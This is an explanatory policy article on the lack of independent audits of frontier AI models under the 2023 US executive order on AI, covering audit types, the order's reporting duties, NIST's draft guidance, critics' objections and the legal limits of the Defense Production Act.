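# The absence of independent audits of frontier AI models under the 2023 US executive order

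## What is an independent audit of an AI model?

An independent audit of an AI model is an examination by people the model's developer does not control. The auditors may test how the model behaves or check how the developer has managed its risks. They judge their findings against a stated standard and report to someone who can use the result, such as a regulator or a customer. Company accounts, consumer products and food have long undergone outside checks of this sort, but AI models mostly have not.

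President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. It was the most comprehensive step the US government had taken on AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Among other things, the order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their own safety-test results to the government. The complaint is that nobody outside the company had to run those tests or check the reports. The order did promise "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023), but it did not require developers to submit to an audit. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) took this promise as a sign that it was time to design AI audits, though they conceded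 that the order offered no concrete method for them.

### Testing a model and checking a promise

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the label only while a model stays within a year of the best performance on a broad set of standard tests. The 2023 order used its own legal term, "dual-use foundation model", which focused on how dangerous a model was rather than how it ranked against others. The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. One of the order's examples was helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met this definition even if it had safeguards to block such uses.

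A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations resemble an exam, with fixed questions and a final score. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model fail or cause harm, and they change their approach when an attack doesn't work. The order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with the developer. This definition doesn't require outside testers, so a developer can meet it by having its own staff attack the model.

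A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law, or its own safety policy, requires. It may not require access to the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by May 2025. It distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which is whether a policy and its implementation would keep the risk down. It also prefers "review" for a check against a voluntary policy and reserves "audit" for legal duties, where the procedure is more formal, though few others in the debate make this distinction.

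Either sort of work can count as an audit if there is a standard to measure the developer against. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require "articulated expectations" and the aim of holding somebody to account, so a score that a laboratory publishes out of curiosity would not qualify. Stating the expectations is often the hard part. The AI Now Institute, a critic of relying on audits to govern the technology industry, cites Cathy O'Neil, the founder of one of the first firms to audit algorithms, who said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. General-purpose models raise the same difficulty because people use them for almost anything. An auditor can report on whether such a model helps with bioweapons, but there is no standard for judging whether it is "safe" overall.

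### Who does the testing

People in the field usually classify auditors by their relationship to the company they examine. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) combines a survey of 152 people in and around algorithm auditing with a scan of the field that sets out the usual labels. First-party audits are done by the company's own staff, second-party audits by a contractor the company hires, and third-party audits by independent researchers or organisations that have no contract with the company.

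Their examples involve older and simpler systems than frontier models, but they show the trade-offs well. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case made headlines in 2018 partly because the results of internal reviews rarely become public. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired O'Neil's firm to audit it, then drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings and requiring a nondisclosure agreement to read the report. ProPublica's journalists did not need permission to analyse a score that predicted which defendants would reoffend. They found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

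In the survey, 58% of second-party auditors and half of third-party auditors lacked access to the data or technical parts of the system under audit, while all first-party auditors had access. These percentages are rough because the groups were small, with 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. The difference is still what one would expect, since first-party auditors are staff and can examine almost any part of a system, though they rarely publish their findings. A third-party auditor such as a newspaper is free to publish, but only has the information it could obtain.

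The labels for auditors are used inconsistently. When pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, advertised a "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had helped to write, many researchers protested in an open letter. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" under the EU's Digital Services Act. Farley and Lansang call the hired auditor "external" and keep "third-party" for researchers who audit without an invitation. Draft auditing guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses "second party" for an organisation that audits its own suppliers.

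Most proposals for auditing frontier models break the no-contract rule. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want third-party auditors to see a great deal of confidential material, which a company is unlikely to hand over without a contract. Read literally, the rule would even exclude the accountants who audit a listed company's books, since the company pays them. Those accountants are more independent than ordinary contractors because they follow standards their client did not write and answer to an overseer that can discipline them. A contract alone therefore doesn't determine whether an auditor is a third party. A firm is a second party if the developer picks it, instructs it and can silence it, but it has a fair claim to be a third party if it reports against an outside standard on terms the developer cannot rewrite, even if the developer pays it.

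Government testing counts as third-party testing. Costanza-Chock and colleagues list the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US public agency, among third-party auditors, and Quality Austria (2018), a certification body, gives audits by public authorities as its example of third-party audits. A state institute does not rely on the developer's fees, but it may still need the developer's permission. A food inspector with a legal right of entry can inspect a business that refuses, whereas an institute that relies on a company's agreement to lend it a model cannot test the model if the company refuses. If the institute measures what the model can do without holding it to any standard, it has carried out an evaluation, not an audit.

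### One invented model, four checks

Suppose a company trains a model called Tern. The company has promised in its safety policy not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon unless strong safeguards are in place. To test Tern, the company's biologists recruit forty volunteers with no scientific training. Half use Tern to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, and half use a search engine. Experts then grade the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer used. The Tern group does slightly better. The company reports that the model gives no substantial help and prepares to launch it.

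That result may well be right, because the biologists know the model, can switch off its safeguards, and can rerun anything that looks odd. But a reader outside the company cannot tell whether this was the only trial or the most favorable of several, or whether anyone defined "substantial" before seeing the grades.

Next, a hired firm repeats the test with new volunteers and gets the same result. This makes it much less likely that the company made mistakes in its figures or invented them. But the firm used the same test design, so if one afternoon was too short for a novice to learn to use Tern well, both tests have that flaw. The firm also wants the company to hire it again next year, and Homewood and colleagues list the wish to keep large clients as one reason a reviewer may wrongly clear a company.

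A state institute then writes its own test. Its specialists skip the written plans and ask Tern to work out why a series of laboratory experiments failed, which it does better than most graduate students. This is new evidence about the danger itself, from something neither the company nor its contractor had tested. If the institute had found nothing, that would have shown only that these testers could not get this version of the model to show the ability in the weeks they had. The institute also cannot tell from its test whether the company will retrain Tern before the launch.

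Finally, an auditor reads the test logs and interviews staff to check whether the company followed its safety policy. She finds that the policy required a test of the final version, but the company tested one six weeks older. Expertise in virology would not have revealed this. Yet if everything had been in order, she could have certified only that the company followed its policy. A company can follow a weak policy exactly and still release a dangerous model. It can also write promises that are nearly impossible to break, since an auditor cannot fault a developer for not doing what it only said it might do. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original policy described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and that Anthropic's said the company "may also solicit" outside expert advice before it decides.

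The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less than that. Accountants call this the "expectations gap," and Brundage and colleagues expect the same problem with AI. The gap also makes it unclear what critics mean when they say the 2023 order lacked independent audits. The order's reporting duty covered only the first of Tern's four checks, the company's own. One critic may want an outsider to repeat the developer's tests, another may want the state to run different ones, and a third may care mainly about whether developers keep their promises. No single remedy would satisfy all three.

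### Five questions to put to any scheme

Audits in other industries have repeatedly failed in the same ways. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists auditors who were compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them, auditors who struggled to get access, and findings that nondisclosure agreements kept hidden. Five questions show better than the labels do where a scheme for auditing AI models is open to the same failures.

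1. Who tests? It could be the developer's staff, a contractor, a public body or an independent firm. Competence matters here as much as independence, since a tester who understood language models but not virology would have missed what mattered in Tern.

2. Who chooses the tester? A developer with a free choice can shop for a lenient one. Farley and Lansang warn that a hired auditor who hopes for repeat business is under pressure to publish narrow and positive findings. Brundage and colleagues would limit the shopping with standard terms of engagement, and would make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor.

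3. What access does the tester get? This can run from the product that every customer sees to the inside of the model and the company's own records. Tern's testers needed a version without safeguards, because a polite refusal reveals little about what the model knows.

4. Who sees the result? When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, four could point to published results, and several blamed client confidentiality. A private finding can still lead the developer to fix the model, but it does nothing for a customer or a legislator who has to decide whether to trust it. One compromise, which Brundage and colleagues favour, is a public summary with the full report going to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

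5. What follows from a bad result? Quite possibly nothing. In the same 2022 survey, four auditors in five had recommended changes that never happened, and 65% could not get a commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date. For developers of frontier models, Homewood and colleagues describe responses that range from holding back a release until the company complies to carrying on as planned. In the version they call "minimalist", a failed review delays nothing.

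## What did the 2023 order make developers report, and who checked it?

The 2023 order made developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Officials could read the reports and ask questions, but nobody had to check that the answers were true.

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report before it had a model to test. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

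### What developers had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register required developers to report any current or planned work on a dual-use foundation model, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and how they protected them. Finally, they had to report red-team results and what they had done, such as fixing a weakness the testers had found, to meet "safety objectives" that the order left to the company.

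Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Once the guidance was written, they were to report how their models performed in tests based on it.

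Because the order covered the results of "any" testing a developer "has conducted", a company that had tested its model for help with biological weapons but not for self-replication had to report only the results of the tests it had run. The leading developers did run such tests, but they decided which ones to run and how much effort to put into them. The interim list also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions all three.

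It is less clear whether developers would have had to run the NIST-based tests or only to report any they ran. The clause is worded as if the tests would take place, but it contains no instruction to run them. A shared method would at least have let officials compare companies' results.

The order's definition of red-teaming did not specify who should do it, but section 4.1 directed NIST to establish guidelines "to enable developers of AI" to conduct red-teaming tests. Its drafters evidently expected developers to test their own models.

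### NIST's guidance stayed a draft

NIST had 270 days to write the guidelines, which made them due on 26 July 2024. It published a first draft that day, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It published a second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out.

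NIST moved faster on other parts of its work. A copy of its list of what it had produced under the order, held by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025), includes final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, but only a draft on misuse. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called the misuse guidance a draft in a March 2026 update.

Commerce doesn't seem to have thought that a published draft of NIST's guidance was enough to trigger the reports based on that guidance, though one could argue that it was. When Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, six weeks after the first draft of the guidance, it copied most of the order's clause on red-team results but dropped the words about NIST's guidance. The explanation that accompanied the rule repeated the interim list of four dangers. In practice, the government was probably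 asking for the results of whatever tests developers had chosen to run for as long as the order lasted.

Final guidance would have made the reports more informative. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advised developers to choose red teams for their ability to succeed. Independence from the developer was one factor to consider, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. The draft also advised developers to compare the team's time and resources with those of a real attacker, and to make up for any gap by giving the team more access or an easier task. It recommended recording who was on the team, what access it had and how long it worked. With those records, an official could have seen whether a reassuring result came from a few employees who had little time to test the model.

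But the guidance was voluntary, and companies could follow it in whatever way "they deem appropriate". The reporting duty might have given it some force, since developers would have had to report on tests based on it. But the duty still wouldn't have required third-party evaluators or auditors, whom the draft welcomed as a "complement" to the developer's own work.

NIST's other relevant task was to start work on the auditing guidance that the order called for. On its page tracking the order, NIST grouped this task with red-teaming and listed the same draft on misuse under both. It also listed Dioptra, free software that measures how much certain attacks degrade an AI system, along with a testing programme called ARIA and a public challenge on generative AI. These all help with testing, but as NIST described them, none set out what an auditor of a frontier model should examine or whom the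 auditor should report to.

### Which models counted

The order used computing power to decide who had to report. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a cluster of linked machines that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and capacity. At that speed, a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

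Computing power is a crude stand-in for danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts. Take Tern, the invented model whose makers tested it on forty volunteers. Suppose it has 10^12 parameters and learns from 2 × 10^13 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from what happens to each parameter for each token. The model performs one multiplication and one addition with it while processing the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. For Tern:

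6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

Tern is 20% over the threshold, so the company must report. But the total depends on how the company counts operations. Computer chips often do a multiplication and an addition as a single step, which Commerce's proposed rule counted as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have reached 6 × 10^25 and concluded that it didn't have to report. The total also depends on the model's design, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Tern used a tenth of them, its total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, far below the threshold.

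An outsider who knew a model's active parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on could quickly check the developer's calculation of training compute. Developers often keep both figures secret, so the government relied on the developers' calculations to learn which of them had to report.

### A survey, then a proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sent on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 29 January the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results".

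The order's reporting section set no safety standard for models to pass, and it did not require a company to report before releasing a model. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, made it sound stricter when he told a reporter that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came closer to describing the arrangement, in which officials would review what the companies sent. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes her as saying that companies would share their safety data "so we can review it".

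By October 2024, the companies had notified the Commerce Department of red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The announcement did not name the companies or describe any results.

The survey covered only one point in time, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", so on 11 September 2024 Commerce published a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the order's minimum was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected new respondents to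 spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

Under the rule, a company would email the Bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring or building a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers. It would have seven days to clarify unclear ones, though it could ask for longer.

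These steps could catch a missing answer, but they included no routine check on whether an answer was true. No official had to compare the reported results with the test logs, visit the company or rerun a test. The Bureau could have asked for more evidence, because its questions could cover any "other information" about a model's safety and reliability, and the Defense Production Act allows inspections. The rule made neither a regular part of the process. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, which probably deters companies from making up results, but the law does much less about a weak test that a company reports accurately.

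The Bureau said it wanted to know whether American companies were building models that military suppliers could rely on, and what dangers those models might pose to national defence. That purpose helps explain why it put the rule among its regulations for industry surveys, which typically ask about topics such as employment, supply chains and finances. Such surveys can work well enough when respondents have little reason to slant their answers, but a developer has more reason to do so when describing the dangers of a product it is about to sell.

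The public would not have seen the companies' answers. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing confidential business information from such surveys unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. There is a good case for secrecy about how a model might help with a biological weapon, or about where a company keeps its weights. But the secrecy also meant that independent researchers couldn't look for mistakes in the answers to make up for the lack of an official check.

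Some of the gaps were easy to fix. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked the Bureau to collect anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Chaudhry also asked for the raw data, because companies usually report averages, which can hide one dangerous result in a thousand attempts. A third proposal was a confidential channel for employees to warn the Bureau if their company's report misrepresented their findings. These changes would have made a misleading report harder to write and easier to spot, but the developer would still have run or arranged the tests.

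### Tern's filing, step by step

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect. Tern's makers plan to train it from June to September and launch it in November.

On 15 April the company emails the Bureau that it plans a training run above 10^26 operations. The Bureau has to trust the company's calculation. If the company rents its machines, the cloud provider's report is a partial cross-check, since it gives the cluster's computing power but not what anyone trained there.

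The Bureau then asks about the training plan and security. The company describes its locks, access rules and defences against hackers. An outside security firm could try to break in and report the results to the Bureau, but the rule doesn't require such a test.

The company sends another notice in July and a third on 15 October, which covers the run that has just ended. On 20 October the Bureau sends its questions, including one about red-team results, and the company has 30 days, until 19 November, to answer. Meanwhile, the company's biologists run their trial and conclude that Tern gives a novice no substantial help.

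An outside check would have been most useful here. Another team could have repeated the trial, or government scientists could have gotten access to Tern and written their own test. The government was building some capacity to do this. Section 4.1(b) of the order told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and the White House said that by October 2024 the department had used its tools to test models for nuclear risks. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) had also begun testing new models under agreements with two developers. But the order's reporting requirement did not oblige developers to give anyone access to their models.

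The company launches Tern on 10 November, as the rule allows, and sends its answers on the 19th. An official notices that the number of volunteers is missing, and the company supplies it within 14 days. She then asks what "substantial" meant, and the company explains within seven days. She now has a complete and clear account of the trial. But unless she thinks to ask, she won't learn two things that an auditor with the test logs would have found: whether the biologists ran an earlier trial that went worse, and that they tested a version six weeks older than the one on sale.

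After that, a company with no new run or cluster above the thresholds need only confirm this each quarter, and it can stop after seven such quarters. The Bureau's explanation of the rule also mentions reporting changes to earlier information, but under the rule's own wording, only a new run or cluster triggers another round of questions. If staff discovered the following March that Tern could do something dangerous, the Bureau might not hear of it until the company next trained a large model. Chaudhry wanted companies to report such discoveries within a week.

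### The end of the survey and the rule

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 23 January he signed a new order directing his advisers to identify any actions under the old one that might conflict with his policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. No final rule appears to have followed, so the quarterly reports probably never started. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal or told the companies in its survey that they could stop reporting. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the president's instruction to use it to require these reports no longer applied.

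### Independent evaluation of AI that the government uses

The order mentioned independent evaluation in one place, a section on the government's own use of AI. Section 10.1(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and operations, 150 days to issue guidance to those agencies. The guidance was to include recommendations on "external testing for AI" and "independent evaluation of vendors' claims" about how well their products work and limit risks.

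These were only recommendations to agencies, and they placed no duty on developers. By contrast, the same section called for "required" minimum practices when an agency's AI affected people's rights or safety. An agency could arguably follow the recommendations by having its own staff evaluate a product, since they are independent of the vendor. The recommendations also did not cover AI in national security systems.

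The budget office issued two policies in 2024. M-24-10 required agencies to assess, test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and M-24-18 covered how agencies buy AI.

If Tern's makers sold it to an office that handles welfare benefits, the order provided for advice that someone independent should check the company's claims about it. When the same company reported to Commerce under section 4.2 that Tern would not help a novice make a biological weapon, the order provided for no such check. This may be partly because a buyer can make an evaluation a condition of the sale, while Commerce had nothing to withhold from a developer that filed its reports on time.

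## What did critics object to, and could the order have required audits?

When Biden signed the order, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that "the companies can't grade their own homework here". He added that the administration had set standards and would make sure companies met them, according to Michigan Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI with new 'pressure tests'*. A day later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that companies would have to describe their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", as Henshall reported in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023).

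The order did leave companies to evaluate their own models. NIST was to specify some of the tests in its guidance on red-teaming, but developers would run the tests, judge the results and report them to the government. Raimondo's staff could assess a company's precautions, but the order gave them no standard to judge by and no action to take if they found the precautions poor. White House officials told NPR that enforcement powers would be up to Congress.

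Zients's phrase better describes an earlier arrangement. Michigan Public reported that in 2023, before the order, the White House had worked with the major developers on voluntary commitments to have third parties red-team their systems before release. Unlike those commitments, the order had legal force, but it required developers only to report test results, no matter who had run the tests.

### Complaints that the order did too little

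Critics who wanted a stronger order had several different complaints, and an audit would have answered only some of them.

A writer in DC Journal found it odd that companies did not have to red-team their riskiest models and only had to report the tests they chose to run. Friedler, Haven and Chen (2023), in *How the AI Executive Order and OMB memo introduce accountability*, read the same clause as requiring companies to test their models in advance, following NIST's guidance. The disagreement never mattered in practice because NIST did not finish the guidance.

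Even a firm duty to test would not have required companies to undergo an audit. Friedler and colleagues point out that a red team should be separate from the people who built the system but may still work for the same company. The DC Journal writer made another point, closer to auditing, that the order set no minimum for the safety measures a company took after finding a problem. Without some minimum, an outside auditor examining Tern, the invented model, could confirm that its makers had fixed something but not that they had fixed enough.

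The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law complained that the role of independent researchers was "glaringly missing". It was partly concerned about their legal risk. American law gives some protection to people who look for security flaws in good faith, including an exemption from the copyright rules against breaking digital locks. It was unclear whether this protection covered someone who tricks a chatbot into giving discriminatory or harmful answers, since that isn't strictly a security flaw. The Center wanted agencies to settle the question and extend the protection where it fell short. That would have helped outsiders test models they could already use, but it would not have required developers to give anyone access.

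In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) warned that red-teaming could become a "rubber stamp", a superficial way for companies to certify their own products. They wanted it to be independent, with outside oversight of what the red team looks for, who sits on it and what counts as success. For a healthcare chatbot, they expected academics and a rival company's engineers to spot different faults, and both groups to overlook things that advocates for underserved patients would look for. They also noted that it takes expertise to tell whether an AI-generated recipe for a bioweapon would work. Of the criticisms, this one bears most directly on auditing, because it concerns who sets the standard as well as who runs the test.

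Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* from the White House's summary, a few hours before the full text came out. He asked whether the public would see the test results, whether they would arrive before or after a product's release, and what would happen if scientists foresaw a risk that the company had not adequately tested. The details that emerged later justified his concerns. The Commerce Department would receive the results in confidence, possibly after the launch, and a scientist with a new worry had no way to make a company test for it.

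Marcus wanted peer review by independent scientists, and he had earlier called for an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs. Drug companies run or pay for most of their own trials, but FDA staff review the data and can refuse approval. Peer reviewers would also be independent but could not stop a release. An audit would have met his demand for outside review but still left a company free to launch a dangerous product.

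Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, was more concerned about what the reports left out. In *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* (2023), he said companies should disclose their training data, the measures they used to manage a model in service, and how well their fixes worked. He suggested that a body like the Financial Accounting Standards Board could oversee the disclosures. That board doesn't conduct audits but writes the rules that auditors check American companies' accounts against, so O'Reilly was asking for the kind of rules that have to exist before an audit can start.

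After reading the full order, O'Reilly became much harsher, objecting that the duty applied only to future models trained with "orders of magnitude" more computing power than any current one. He was right that it covered no model then on sale, but he exaggerated the gap. Henshall cites an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation, that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch also found that the computing power used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that pace, a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months.

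The last complaint came from Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, who told Henshall that it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. An independent audit wouldn't have settled this. If an outside laboratory had found that Tern could guide a novice to a dangerous virus, officials would have had better evidence but would have been just as unsure what they could do with it. Toner said the order had a more modest aim. Companies were saying that they didn't know what their systems could do, and she said the government wanted to be better informed. An audit would have served that aim well, since it makes information more reliable even when nobody has the power to act on it.

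### Complaints that it did too much

Other critics thought the order already went too far. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it a "knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape" and preferred better enforcement of existing laws, according to The Washington Times (2023). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the administration would turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI".

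In early 2024, twenty state attorneys general raised the legal version of this objection in a letter to Raimondo, which said the order lacked legal authority. Commenting on the letter, the Utah Attorney General said the administration could not "simply bypass congressional authority". In March a House subcommittee held a hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the Act existed to secure critical supplies in a war or an emergency, and that AI was neither a war nor a temporary emergency.

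Mace also raised a practical worry by quoting John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought the government's file on AI developers would be a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. Compulsory audits would have made this risk worse in one respect, because the audit firms would have held some of the same secrets.

These critics objected to the reporting requirement, not to audits, but requiring audits would have taken at least as much legal authority as requiring reports.

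### What the Defense Production Act allows

The order did not name the part of the Act it relied on. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies it as section 705, based on the order's wording and Commerce's later statements. Section 705, published in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to obtain information from "any person", to require reports and the keeping of records, to inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", and to take sworn testimony. A court can order someone who defies a subpoena to comply. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would do little to deter a large developer, though the prison term might deter its executives.

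The president may use these powers only as "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act, which is about national defence. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Under section 705, an official could plausibly have visited Tern's makers, read the biologists' test logs and questioned them under oath. In the logs, she would have seen what the company's answers to Commerce could leave out, such as an earlier trial that went worse. The government could also have told the company beforehand to keep the logs. This would have been a real outside check by a public body, and the section's wording covers it about as clearly as it covers the reports. However, the order required Commerce only to collect information, reports and records.

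It is less clear whether officials could have insisted on testing Tern themselves. A model is arguably "property" that they could inspect, and inspecting it could include running it, just as inspecting a machine may require switching it on. But the section doesn't define inspection, and Commerce has mostly used its powers under the section to survey industries that matter to defence. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, find that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities". They think it unlikely that a president can make developers submit their models for review, and recommend voluntary testing instead.

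### Could the government have required a private auditor?

Section 705 gives its powers to the president, who has delegated them to the Commerce Department. It does not mention private auditors.

The government might have hired an audit firm to help with its own inspection. Officials would have defined the inquiry and received the findings, while the firm supplied the virologists and engineers the department lacked. A developer could have objected that Congress gave the power to the government, not to a contractor that might later work for a rival. This arrangement still looks easier to defend than an order requiring developers to hire auditors themselves. The public would have gained little, because the Act's confidentiality rule would usually have kept the findings secret.

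Most proposals for frontier audits would instead have the developer engage the auditor. The president's power to "require such reports" gives this some support, since an auditor's findings are a kind of report. But the section is about getting information from people. Making a company commission and pay for a new investigation, and give an outsider access to its systems, demands much more than making it tell the government what it knows. Requiring a company to run new tests would have raised a milder form of the same problem. That may be why the order's drafters asked for the results of tests a company "has conducted".

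Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act allowed the government to require even the reports. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army, told Henshall that using it to require disclosure was "very aggressive" and could face a challenge. He thought a lawsuit unlikely because almost all the companies affected were working with the government voluntarily. An audit would have cost them more than reporting and exposed more of their secrets, so they might have been less willing to accept one.

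Much depends on how broadly "national defence" is read. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the Act's definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". The firm left open whether the disclosures fell within it. In July 2024, when nobody had yet sued, the Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments against the order's legality "legally dubious". But it also found the order's use of section 705 unusual, because past surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas the order required reports indefinitely.

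Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the order exceeded what the Act allows. She says the president's discretion under section 705 extends only to administering the Act, and the Act's purpose is to keep critical goods and services available for national defence. AI was not in short supply. She adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance.

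Her argument is weaker against the reporting clause than against the order as a whole. Several of the purposes she criticises, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, come from the order's general statements of policy, whereas the red-team reports dealt with biological weapons, hacking and similar dangers. Friedler and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that relying on the Act had confined the reports to national defence and critical infrastructure.

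Mehra also describes an order that she thinks would be lawful. It would name specific threats and tie each demand to a concrete defence need, and it could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defence networks. So Mehra, though a sceptic, accepts that the Act might support some compulsory testing. Requiring outside audits would have needed a further argument, which is easiest to make for dangers such as cyberattacks and hardest for a general check on whether a developer keeps its promises.

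Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, read the Act far more broadly. He told Henshall that the government would step in if a company reported a dangerous model, and could block its release or even order its deletion. Blanchard thought such action would be "a stretch".

Hammond's reading depends on more than section 705, which only covers gathering information. The Act's strongest powers are in Title I, which lets the president put government contracts ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements. An outside audit could have been one of those requirements. The Institute considers allocating chips this way very unlikely, because it would be a more aggressive use of the allocation power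 than any before, and no government has used that power since the end of the Cold War.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth renewed the debate over the Act's reach by threatening to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, whose broader powers remain largely untested. He points out that the threat was far more coercive than the reporting duty Republicans had called overreach. Biden's precedent would make it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but wouldn't make every demand on an AI company lawful.

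The order could probably have directed officials to check what developers reported, but it probably could not have forced developers to hire private auditors without action by Congress.

The government could also have attached conditions to federal money. The order threatened to cut off federal life-sciences funding from laboratories that ignored its standards for buying synthetic DNA, which the DC Journal writer praised as the one place where the administration had used its power. The Institute for Law & AI lists funding conditions among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI. Agencies might similarly have refused to buy from developers without an outside audit, but a developer that did not need federal business could have ignored this condition.

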